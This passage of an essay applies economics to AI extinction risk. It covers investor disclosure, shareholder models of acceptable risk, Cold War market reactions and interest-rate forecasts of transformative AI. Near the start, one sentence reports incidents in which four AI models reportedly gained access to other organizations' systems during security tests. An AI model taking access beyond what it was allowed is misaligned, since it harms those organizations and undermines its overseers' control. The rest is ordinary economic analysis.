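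Under US securities law, investors can recover losses if a prospectus misstates or leaves out something important. A clear warning makes such a claim much harder to win. The warning wouldn't help the company after extinction, when nobody could sue, but it could help a great deal after a smaller accident that lowered the share price. Courts have also allowed investors to sue companies that described a risk as merely possible after it had already happened. That gives Anthropic a reason to disclose actual failures, such as the incidents in which Mills says four models gained access to other organizations' systems during security tests.

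The warning doesn't make any of these events less likely. An alarmed reader can decline to buy the shares but still faces the same danger as those who buy them. Disclosure might help indirectly if regulators or customers acted on what they learned. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone other than investors. That prospectus would reduce the danger only if someone who read it had the power to make the company change its plans.

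## Shareholders who would die in the catastrophe

If the fast plan in the boardroom example went wrong, the company's shareholders would die with everyone else. The plan can therefore make even shareholders who care only about themselves worse off while raising the price of their shares.

### When money cannot undo the harm

A common defense of maximizing market value comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1970 that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals. If a company pays its shareholders an extra $100, they can give it to charity themselves. Hart and Zingales accept this argument for charity but reject it when a company's harm is inseparable from how it makes money. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could spend their profits on gun control, but it might be more efficient for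 Walmart not to sell the magazines. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to use the profits to repair the harm.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a company chooses between a clean plan and a dirty one that earns more but harms outsiders. Each shareholder gives that harm a weight between zero and one, where one means a dollar of harm to others matters as much as a dollar of profit. Suppose the clean plan earns $100, while the dirty plan earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution damage. The dirty plan gives the company a higher market value, but a shareholder whose weight is above five-sixths would vote for the clean one.

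A shareholder would need only a little concern for others to reject the fast plan, which adds $350 billion to the company's expected value. At $10 million a life, a 10 percent chance of 8 billion deaths is an expected harm of $8,000 trillion. A shareholder who gave that harm a weight of only one in 20,000 would count it as $400 billion and vote for the cautious plan.

Hart and Zingales assumed that the harm does not affect shareholders directly. They considered a version in which pollution hurts everyone, but thought it too strong to assume that every externality affects every person. They later allowed, in *The New Corporate Governance*, that shareholders might care about environmental damage because it "affects them directly". Extinction affects every shareholder directly, so market value and shareholder welfare can differ even if shareholders care only about themselves.

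### The value of a shareholder's own life

Suppose someone's shares in the AI company would be worth $100,000 under the cautious plan. Under the fast plan they would be worth $150,000 if people survive and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of extinction, the shareholder's expected financial gain is $100,000 × (0.5 − 1.5p). If they value their life at $10 million, the fast plan also costs them $10 million × p. The two are equal when:

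100,000 × (0.5 − 1.5p) = 10,000,000 × p

The shareholder would accept the fast plan only if its risk of death were below about 0.5 percent. The board would accept a risk of up to one third on the shareholder's behalf, nearly 70 times as high. At the 10 percent risk the board is considering, the fast plan gives the shareholder an expected gain of $35,000 and a risk of death that they would count as a $1 million loss.

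The limit depends heavily on how many shares a person owns:

| Value of shares under the cautious plan | Highest acceptable extinction risk |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.5% |
| $1 million | 4.3% |
| $10 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 33% |

The lower rows are much less reliable than the first because economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, and people usually demand disproportionately more money to accept large ones. Someone who would accept $10,000 for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death might refuse any sum for a 1 in 2 risk.

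The calculation may also count some losses twice, since part of the value of being alive is being able to spend one's savings. Correcting for this barely changes the limit for the person with $100,000 in shares, but it raises the limit for the person with $10 million from 20 percent to a third, the same as the board's. A limit that high would make sense only if this person valued being alive no more than their shares, which suggests that $10 million is far too low a value for the life of someone so rich.

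### How much risk would people accept for faster growth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent each year society uses it but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because beyond that point a 1 percent chance of death outweighs 10 percent growth. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States today at about $250,000, or six times average consumption.

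The result depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying. With a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the value of life rises slowly relative to consumption. Society would use the AI for 40 years, accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if it survived. With a risk aversion of 2, satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, so society would stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. If the AI were twice as dangerous, society would not use it in either case.

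In a second model, AI permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but poses a single, immediate risk of extinction. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. It also covers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that raises growth to 10 percent and halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
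|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A person with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept only a small chance of dying, even in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and treating it as worse would lower the limits on acceptable risk.

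Jones's formulas also help correct the 20 percent limit for the person with $10 million in shares. Suppose this person spends $400,000 a year, ten times the average, and has 40 years left. With a risk aversion of 1, they would value their life at about $130 million and accept a risk of up to about 3 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, they would value it at about $1.1 billion, and the limit would fall below half a percent. Rich shareholders may therefore be no more willing to gamble than small ones, although they have much more money to gain.

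In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what people would pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. Americans together would pay roughly $34 trillion to avoid that risk, while the board in the example would pay at most $15 billion.

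How much society should spend on safety depends on how well the spending reduces the risk. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent extinction risk over the next ten years, half of which is avoidable. Spending a year's output would remove half of the avoidable risk. Even so, people who cared only about themselves should spend 15.8 percent of output on safety every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in a third of them, typically because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

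*The Economics of p(doom)* considers a planner deciding whether to build AI that would raise growth to 30 percent a year, when people discount the future at 3 percent. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below about 45 percent. The limit falls to about 1 in 100,000 if risk aversion is 2.

The first of these figures is hard to believe because the model values being alive so highly. Its published limits imply that people already consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be better than death. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in the same calculation raises the limit from 1 in 100,000 to about 8 percent, which is still well below the one third that the board would accept.

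Growiec and Prettner also point out that the decision-makers may not be typical. A few leaders of AI companies could take the gamble for everyone, and their past success in business suggests that they are less averse to risk than most people. If so, their preferences might be closer to the top row of Jones's table, while those of most people they put at risk would be closer to the lower rows.

### People who expect AI to lengthen their lives

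Some people might reasonably accept a much higher risk, because they expect to die without advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live another 1,400 years. In his simplest model, building the AI increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

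This limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent. If AI added the full amount but people discounted future years at 3 percent, the limit would be about 44 percent, because most of the extra centuries would count for very little.

The 97 percent figure also compares building the AI immediately with never building it, but the choice between a fast and a cautious plan is usually about timing. Suppose the cautious plan would deliver the same medical benefits two years later, without the extinction risk. Someone with the average life expectancy in Bostrom's model has about a 5 percent chance of dying during those two years, so they should accept an extinction risk of at most roughly 5 percent to avoid the delay. A healthy person in their early twenties should accept less than 0.2 percent. Someone old or ill enough to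 face a 10 percent chance of death each year might accept 19 percent, and could rationally favor the fast plan even if they owned no shares.

When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that waiting a few years for safer technology is often worthwhile, and waiting longer is worthwhile if the initial risk is high and safety research is slow. He says he considers only people already alive. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse, although they too could benefit from longer lives. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for racing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances. The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient can consent to an operation, while an AI company's gamble includes people who would refuse.

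Self-interest does not always favor caution. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. But a share price is a poor guide to how much risk is worth taking for a longer life. The price depends on what the company can charge for its products, and would be the same whether it earned that money by curing heart disease or by selling advertisements.

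### Why frightened shareholders keep their shares

Even if the fast plan makes most shareholders worse off, fear of extinction gives them no reason to sell and drive the price down, because selling does not protect them. The person with $100,000 in shares faces a 10 percent chance of extinction whether they sell or not, and if they sell before the plan is announced, they give up an expected gain of $35,000.

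Even a large group of sellers would have little lasting effect. Hart and Zingales argue that if investors with moral objections sold a company's shares, others would buy them for the higher return, pushing the price back up. If the price stayed low, the shares would end up with the people who cared least about the harm, and they would then control the company.

A vote is different because it can change the company's plan. Each shareholder's vote is unlikely to decide the result, but it matters only if it is decisive, so Hart and Zingales expect people to vote as if it will be. For the person with $100,000 in shares, stopping the fast plan would be worth about $965,000 after subtracting the lost profit. Voting against the plan costs them almost nothing unless the vote succeeds.

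A successful vote also solves the free-rider problem. Shareholders could in theory pool their money to pay a company to behave better, but each would prefer to let the others pay. If the company itself chooses the safer plan, every shareholder has to bear the cost in proportion to their holding. In the boardroom example, the safer plan costs $350 billion, so a person with $100,000 in shares would give up $35,000.

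There is some evidence that shareholders will vote for things other than profit. Hart and Zingales report that in 2021, 81 percent of DuPont's shareholders backed a proposal to make the company disclose how much plastic it releases. But disclosure costs a company little, so such votes are weak evidence of whether investors would give up a quarter of a company's value for safety.

Votes are also counted by share. If everyone valued their life at $10 million, anyone with more than about $2.9 million in shares would favor the fast plan at a 10 percent risk, so a few large holders could outvote many small ones. Most people also do not cast their own votes. When Friedman wrote in 1970, households directly owned about 80 percent of listed US shares. Hart and Zingales estimate that this had fallen to 27 percent by 2017, when institutions held 60 percent. A pension fund manager who believes the job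 is to maximize financial returns might vote for the fast plan on behalf of thousands of savers who would each reject it.

Hart and Zingales suggest that fund managers could poll their investors, or that fund companies could offer index funds that are identical except in how they vote. A saver could choose a fund that always voted against risking extinction, without paying more or giving up diversification. Such a fund could do little at a company whose founders hold most of the votes, but it might influence one where every share carries the same vote.

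### Amoral drift

Even if most shareholders would vote for the cautious plan, a takeover could lead them to abandon it. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to give less and less weight to the harm they cause.

Suppose investors expect the board to choose the cautious plan, so the company is worth $1.0 trillion. A bidder offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at $1.2 trillion. The bidder intends to follow the fast plan, which would make the company worth $1.35 trillion and carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. The bidder also announces that if more than half the shareholders accept, the rest will have to sell at a price that values the company at $1.1 trillion.

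The person with $100,000 in shares should accept, whatever they expect others to do. If the bid fails, they will have sold for $120,000 and can buy the shares back for $100,000. If it succeeds, they will have $120,000 instead of the $110,000 they would have by refusing. Their decision almost certainly won't determine the outcome, so refusing would cost them money without making them safer. Every small shareholder reasons the same way, so the bid succeeds even if all of them would have voted against it.

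Buying the company to switch it from the fast plan to the cautious one is much harder. The buyer would pay $1.35 trillion, its value under the fast plan, and lose $350 billion by switching. If a life is valued at $10 million, the lower risk would be worth $1 million to each person on Earth, but no one person would gain nearly enough to cover the loss.

In their version, Hart and Zingales have to assume that people feel morally responsible for harm only when their own choice decides whether it happens. They admit that investors who followed a stricter rule, such as Kant's principle of acting only as one would want everyone to act, might refuse to sell. The selfish version requires only that each shareholder be too small to affect the result.

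This kind of takeover is now rare in the United States. Delaware courts have made it hard for bidders to offer a much lower price to shareholders who hold out, and poison pills effectively force a bidder to win a vote first. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and campaign for change, also need other shareholders to vote with them. Hart and Zingales think some drift may remain because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize market value. Martin Shkreli, for example, said that such a duty prevented his drug company from lowering the price of Daraprim after a fifty-fold increase. Hart and Zingales reply that he could easily have refused to raise the price and cited the damage an increase would do to the company's reputation.

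At AI companies, the pressure may come from inside. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but gave large financial stakes to employees and suppliers, whose cooperation they needed. The chapter suggests this helps explain why OpenAI's board had to take Sam Altman back in 2023. After his dismissal, investors considered marking their stakes down to zero. An employee share sale soon after his return valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter describes its account as partly speculative, and employees may also have trusted Altman more than the board.

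By the earlier calculation, if two engineers both value their lives at $10 million, one with $100,000 in shares would accept an extinction risk of 0.5 percent and one with $10 million in shares would accept 20 percent. The second engineer may value life more as their wealth rises, but until they can sell their shares, they may still be living on an ordinary salary.

The chapter proposes paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. This could encourage precautions against visible failures. But some dangers could take longer to appear than the roughly three years shares typically take to vest, and a company could not take back a bonus after extinction.

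### Investors who own the whole market

Many savers own a small part of nearly every listed company through index funds. One company's bankruptcy barely affects them, but they cannot diversify away a disaster that damages the whole economy. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, argues that the managers of these funds should therefore use their influence over companies to reduce such economy-wide risks. Gordon's main examples are climate change, financial instability and social instability.

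This gives investors a purely financial reason to oppose the fast plan. An owner of the whole market would reject it once the extinction risk passed about half a percent. The limit is almost the same for the person with $100,000 in shares, but only because the two examples happen to use the same ratio. Other companies are worth 100 times as much as the AI company, and the person's life is worth 100 times as much as their shares.

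Gordon's argument applies less well to extinction than to climate change. He wants to raise risk-adjusted returns, but in Barro's model the risk of the world ending, unlike the risk of a survivable disaster, doesn't change the equity premium. A diversified owner should still oppose extinction because the risk of it lowers the payments they can expect, but a fund manager who looked only at the usual measures of market risk could miss that risk.

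The law may also limit how far a board can go for these investors. A Delaware court rejected the claim in the Meta case that directors must protect their shareholders' other investments. Gordon (2023) considers whether directors may choose to do so. He notes that courts sometimes let directors run a company to suit a controlling shareholder. In Sinclair Oil v. Levien, for example, a parent company made its subsidiary pay large dividends, which left the subsidiary short of cash for its own opportunities. If directors can accommodate a controlling owner, Gordon sees no obvious reason why they could not accommodate diversified ones.

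Maximizing the value of the whole market still leaves out the shareholders' lives. If all the world's shares are worth $100 trillion, removing one percentage point of extinction risk adds about $1 trillion to their value, or $12,500 for each of the 80 million expected deaths prevented. Diversification makes a large difference, since the single AI company would pay less than $200 per death, but US agencies would spend about a thousand times the $12,500.

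Diversified owners might also favor the gamble if AI made other companies more profitable. Suppose the fast plan would raise the value of every company by half, taking the whole market from $100 trillion to $150 trillion. An owner of the whole market would then accept an extinction risk of up to one third on financial grounds, the same limit as the AI company's board. A saver with $100,000 in an index fund who valued their life at $10 million would still accept only half a percent.

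## What fear of nuclear war did to saving and share prices

The Cold War is the closest thing to a historical test of how people save and invest when they might all be killed. At its tensest moments, almost half of Americans told pollsters another world war was likely within five years, but they still had to decide how much to save and which shares to hold.

If a nuclear war would kill everyone, fear of it should lead people to save less, which should raise interest rates. Share prices should fall, but companies near likely targets should lose no more than those far away. If the war would leave survivors, fear of being poor afterward gives people a reason to save more, so safe interest rates can fall, and the companies most exposed to the bombs should lose the most.

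Most Americans seem to have expected a nuclear war to leave survivors. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, cites a 1963 survey in which a majority thought the country could recover from one. But in a Gallup poll that year, most people put their own chance of surviving a nuclear war at 50% or less. This complicates any test based on saving, because someone without heirs who expects to die in a war has the same reason to spend now whether the war kills everyone or only half the population.

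### Saving under the threat of war

The economist Joel Slemrod used postwar US data to test whether fear of nuclear war reduced saving. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he added a measure of how threatened people felt to a standard equation for the national saving rate. One measure he tried was the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show, in minutes to midnight, how near it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Saving tended to be lower when the threat was greater.

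However, the clock changed only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, so anything else that lowered saving in a few tense periods could look like an effect of fear. It also reflects the views of a group of scientists, which may differ from those of savers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, it stood at seven minutes to midnight, the same setting as in 1947.

Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings rather than drawing them down. They also reported less favorable changes in their saving and planned to save less relative to their current saving. These differences remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic,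 economic and psychological characteristics.

The psychological controls matter because gloomy people might both fear war and neglect their savings. These controls may not remove the problem entirely, and people don't always describe their fears or finances accurately. Iraq also invaded Kuwait and the United States entered a recession between the two surveys, which complicates the comparison.

Still, both studies support the prediction that people save less when they expect a shorter future, and neither shows any sign that fear of postwar poverty made Americans save more overall. But they can't distinguish fear of extinction from an ordinary fear of dying.

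Lower saving should also raise interest rates, but US rates in the 1980s are a poor test of that. They were high early in the decade mainly because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was fighting inflation.

Raschky and Wang (2017) looked at births instead of savings, and found that birth rates rose in states closer to Cuba nine months after the missile crisis. They thought this was consistent with people discounting the future heavily and seeking more immediate pleasures. In Florida the increase was nearly one extra birth for every 5,000 women. An effect that small is weak support for the theory, especially since it could also have come from couples staying home to follow the news.

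### Thirteen days in October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy saw the evidence on October 16 and told the public on the evening of October 22. Smith, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, quotes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who thought he "might never see another Saturday night".

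The table combines Finer's account with figures from *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (2022), for which Burdekin and Siklos collected daily share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico.

| Date | News | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, October 22 | Kennedy reveals the missiles and announces a naval quarantine of Cuba | US trading ends before his evening address |
| Tuesday, October 23 | Investors react to the address | The S&P 500 falls 2.67% and Canadian shares fall 1.78%, while Mexican shares rise |
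| Wednesday, October 24 | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, writes that he will not act rashly | The gap between the strongest and weakest US industries narrows sharply |
| Sunday, October 28 | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles | Markets are closed |
| Monday, October 29 | Investors react to the withdrawal | The gap between industries almost disappears |

The fall on October 23 was only the third largest of 1962. The S&P 500 had dropped 6.68 percent on May 28, and a journalist who covered that panic called the reasons unfathomable. In The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (2014), Lars Christensen notes that the index "flatlined" over the thirteen days from October 16 to 28. According to FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017), he concluded that investors had understood that the threat of retaliation made war unlikely.

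Christensen's comparison starts six days before the public knew about the crisis, and it leaves out a fall and recovery in share prices. Investors also lacked the most alarming information. Even the US government did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons ready to use against the invasion Kennedy was considering. Steady share prices are therefore poor evidence that the danger was small.

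The economist Scott Sumner, writing for Econlib (2017), warns against taking comfort from small market reactions to a risk of apocalypse. A new 1 percent chance of extinction should lower share prices by only about 1 percent, as on an ordinary bad day. In 1962, when about 3 billion people were alive, the same risk would have meant 30 million expected deaths.

The estimated effect of the crisis on shares depends on the statistical model. Burdekin and Siklos found no significant effect in any of the three countries when they treated all thirteen days alike in a simple model. When they used a model that allowed volatility to change over time, they found that the crisis lowered US returns by almost 0.4 percentage points a day. They suggest that prices may have moved little partly because investors had no obvious way to hedge against a nuclear war and because tension over Cuba had been building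 for months.

### Which companies lost the most

If investors had feared only extinction, it would not have mattered whether a company was based in Manhattan or rural Nebraska. Finer tested this by locating the headquarters of 601 listed companies and comparing companies based in the ten most populous metropolitan areas with those based elsewhere. Both the public and government planners considered those ten areas likely targets.

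On October 23 the big-city companies lost 0.73 percentage points more than the others, after allowing for industry and their usual sensitivity to market movements. Among the larger half of companies, the difference was 0.99 points. Gaps this large rarely appeared when Finer assigned companies to cities at random. Companies in Florida, the state closest to Cuba, also did unusually badly.

Headquarters are a crude measure of exposure, since a company based in New York could have most of its factories in Ohio. That should make any effect harder to detect, so the gap is more impressive than its size suggests. A bigger problem is that the gap largely closed as the crisis ended but then reappeared, which fear of bombing does not explain. Even so, the result is good evidence that some investors had in mind a war that would leave shares in undamaged companies worth owning.

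Other prices fit this interpretation. Shares in industries that supply a war did best on October 23, and shares in those that depend on discretionary spending did worst. Time reported that gold reached its highest London price of the year that day and that speculators pushed up the futures prices of sugar, grains, copper, rubber and cotton. These purchases make sense as preparation for shortages or a long conventional war, but not for human extinction.

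Finer also asked whether the overall fall in share prices was large enough, given what people told pollsters. Using surveys and a list of earlier nuclear crises, he estimated that people would have put the chance of a crisis ending in nuclear war at 9 percent. The small market reaction fit that estimate if risk aversion was 2.0 and war would halve survivors' consumption, or if risk aversion was 1.4 and war would cut consumption by 90 percent. Both values are below the 3 or 4 that Barro used to explain why shares outperform government debt.

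This could mean that investors underreacted, that they were less risk-averse than economists usually assume, or that polls of the public are a poor guide to what investors believed. The last explanation is plausible because the 9 percent comes from beliefs about crises in general, and shareholders may have thought this one less likely to end in war.

### Why government bonds revealed so little

Interest rates should be a better test than share prices, because a short-term government loan has no profits to complicate the calculation. If investors had seen a 1 percent chance that nobody would be alive to collect on a four-week Treasury bill, its price should have fallen by about 1 percent. An extra 1 percent return over four weeks is equivalent to roughly 13 percentage points of extra interest a year.

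Treasury yields barely moved on October 23, according to Finer. Investors could still have seen a 1 percent chance of extinction, because a much smaller perceived chance of a survivable war could have canceled its effect on yields. If such a war would halve everyone's consumption and risk aversion is 3, a dollar afterward would be worth eight times as much as before. As long as the government could still repay, a 0.14 percent chance of that war would raise the price of a Treasury bill by about as much as a 1 percent chance of extinction would lower it.

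Comparing short and long loans helps a little. A brief 1 percent danger of extinction should add about two percentage points to the yearly yield on a six-month bill but only 0.1 points to the yield on a ten-year bond. The gap between long-term and short-term rates should therefore shrink. Burdekin and Siklos found that the gap was fairly stable during the crisis, apart from some sharp one-day rises. Those rises are the opposite of what fear of extinction would produce, and they suggest that investors who wanted safety moved into short-term debt.

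Even this evidence is weak, because the Federal Reserve was managing the money market. The New York Fed later described a particular effort in October and early November to keep conditions there as steady as possible. A central bank that supplies cash whenever rates start to rise can prevent much of the increase that lenders would otherwise have charged.

### Nuclear dangers since 1962

The effect of later nuclear accidents on share prices depended on who was exposed. After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, electric utilities that used nuclear power lost far more value than those that did not. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, one study found that share prices reacted significantly in Sweden and the Netherlands, which were closer to the fallout, but not in Italy or the United States. Nobody expected either accident to end the world, so these studies show only that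 investors can distinguish between companies and places when a danger is local.

North Korea's weapons are a closer parallel to the missile crisis. South Korean shares reacted significantly to the North's first nuclear test, but Huh and Pyun (2018) found no significant reaction to later nuclear events. The Economist's *Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown* reports that South Koreans find it almost impossible to hedge against a Northern attack and that many prefer to ignore the threat. This cannot fully explain investors' calm, because foreigners also own South Korean shares, and most of them would survive a war in Korea and could keep the money if they sold beforehand. Either they think war is very unlikely, or they have learned little from repeated tests.

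In March 2022, Peter Berezin advised staying bullish on shares despite a 10 percent chance of a civilization-ending war. His advice is the most explicit recent attempt to turn a nuclear forecast into an investment plan. BCA Research's *Rising Risk Of A Nuclear Apocalypse* attributed the danger to Vladimir Putin's commitment to changing the government in Kyiv, which would make any lesser result look like a failure. The Week's *Threats of nuclear war are the last thing the economy needed* quoted Berezin's note as acknowledging a "huge margin of error" around any estimate.

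Since nobody can hedge against such a war, he wanted investors to own whatever would rise if it did not happen. Buiter (2022) replied in Project Syndicate that this works only if share prices already reflect the danger. Suppose a share would be worth $100 with no risk of war. At a 10 percent risk it should cost $90, and a buyer would gain about 11 percent once the danger passed. If it still costs $100, the buyer gets no reward for the risk.

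Buiter thought prices were much nearer the second case. In an earlier column in The Jordan Times, *Markets are in denial about nuclear risk*, he wrote that Western share and bond markets had not fallen meaningfully, and that this would barely make sense even if the war had no chance of spreading to NATO. The following year passed without a nuclear war, but that could not settle the argument, because even someone who put the risk at 10 percent would have thought there was a 90 percent chance of no nuclear war.

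The Morning Star reported that peace campaigners called the advice "alarming". Their objection was mainly moral, but CFA Institute's *Nuclear Conflict* (2022) made a financial one. A limited nuclear exchange could kill millions of people without ending life on Earth, and the survivors would still care about their jobs and savings. Berezin's 10 percent was for a war that ended civilization and left out these smaller wars, in which the choice of investments could matter a great deal. An investor worried about them had reason to avoid companies concentrated in likely target cities, as some investors apparently did in 1962.

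## Reading AI extinction risk from interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates to infer whether investors expect AI to transform the world or end it. A 30-year bond covers much of the period in which people expect advanced AI to arrive, whereas the Treasury bills of 1962 covered only a few weeks. Central banks also have less control over long-term yields, while the Federal Reserve was deliberately keeping the bill market calm in 1962.

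The proposal concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Chow and colleagues consider two possible outcomes, economic growth of 30 percent a year and human extinction. They argue that people who expected either one would save less, which would raise real interest rates.

### Why people would stop saving

Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to go without things today, and someone who expects to be dead has even less. The Ramsey rule covers both cases, here with the extinction hazard written separately:

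real interest rate = impatience + extinction hazard + (σ × economic growth)

As before, σ measures how strongly people want to keep their consumption even over time. In the earlier example, raising growth from 2 to 30 percent would raise the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. Real rates never passed 5 percent in the data that Chow and colleagues examined.

Because the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain, the paper also models it with probabilities. The model uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, smoothed into a 2 percent chance each year until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. It assumes that when the technology arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies and an 85 percent chance that growth jumps to 30 percent. It predicts a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI is impossible.

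With those yearly chances, there is about a 37 percent probability that the technology still hasn't arrived after 30 years. Once it has arrived, a dollar is worth nothing if everyone is dead and very little if everyone is rich. A bond that repays in 30 years therefore loses about 60 percent of its value, equivalent to roughly three extra percentage points of interest a year. The table shows how the prediction changes with the forecast.

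| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

### Evidence that expected growth raises rates

Most research estimates real interest rates by subtracting expected inflation from ordinary bond yields, but expected inflation is hard to estimate. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are close to real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But the United States has issued these bonds only since 1997, and the four economies tend to grow and slow together, so the data contain few independent cases.

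*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) added surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, yields on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where the real rate had to be estimated from ordinary bonds and inflation forecasts, the difference was only about 0.2 points. Comparing changes over time gave an average of about 0.5 points.

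The relationship was positive in every comparison, so the theory seems to have the direction right. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and in the larger sample expected growth accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in the level of rates. Almost all of the variation comes from something else, which is a serious weakness for a method that infers investors' beliefs from rates. The paper argues that 30 percent growth would be a large enough shock to outweigh other influences. That is plausible, but no country in the data expected growth anywhere near that high.

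There is even less evidence on extinction, since nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed from year to year. Besides the research on AIDS treatment and Huntington's disease, Chow and colleagues cite a US survey in which people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after controlling for their attitudes to risk. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but it can't show how much a shared danger would change interest rates across a whole economy.

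### What the rate implied in 2023 and implies now

At the end of 2022 the US 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent, having been below zero as recently as that March. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either put very low odds on transformative AI within ten years and no particularly high odds on it within 30 to 50, or were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also used low rates as evidence, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent incompatible with human-level AI within 20 years. A one-year rate is poor evidence about a 20-year horizon, because someone lending until 2024 has little reason to care what happens in 2040.

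Both readings are now out of date, because rates have risen considerably since then. On March 31, 2026 the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin, one of the three economists behind the proposal, still thought this was far from what the rate would be if investors shared the expectations of people in San Francisco.

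The method's result today depends on what the interest rate would have been without AI. The table applies the 2023 model to three possible values for that rate, and attributes the whole difference between each value and the current rate to AI.

| Assumed rate without AI | Rise attributed to AI | Implied chance of transformative AI within about 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8%, the model's own prediction | None | About zero |
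| 1.6%, the rate at the end of 2022 | 1.15 points | About 20% |
| −0.4%, the rate at the start of 2022 | 3.15 points | About 45% |

The reading in the first row is too literal, because the model also predicted too high a rate in 2022. Chow and colleagues advised readers to look at differences, not levels. The readings in the other two rows attribute to AI a rise that has more ordinary explanations. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said the increase since 2020 was probably not because of AI, and that central banks had been raising rates to fight inflation.

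Companies building data centers also push rates up by borrowing. Halperin said in his Mercatus interview that Meta had just issued a bond of roughly $27 billion. AI can raise rates this way even if nobody forecasts 30 percent growth or human extinction, because Meta only has to expect to profit from its computers. Governments that run large deficits compete for the same savings, and lenders may charge more if they doubt that a government will repay. Aging populations can lower rates if people save more for longer retirements.

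Halperin knows of no definitive way to separate these causes. The method is therefore better at ruling out extreme beliefs than at measuring moderate ones. If investors had been confident in 2023 that transformative AI was more likely than not within a decade, rates should have risen by more than six percentage points, but they didn't. An extinction hazard of 1 percent a year, which compounds to a 26 percent chance of extinction over 30 years, would raise rates by only one point. The 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, probably for reasons unrelated to AI, so a hazard of that size could easily go unnoticed.

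### How bonds moved when new AI models came out

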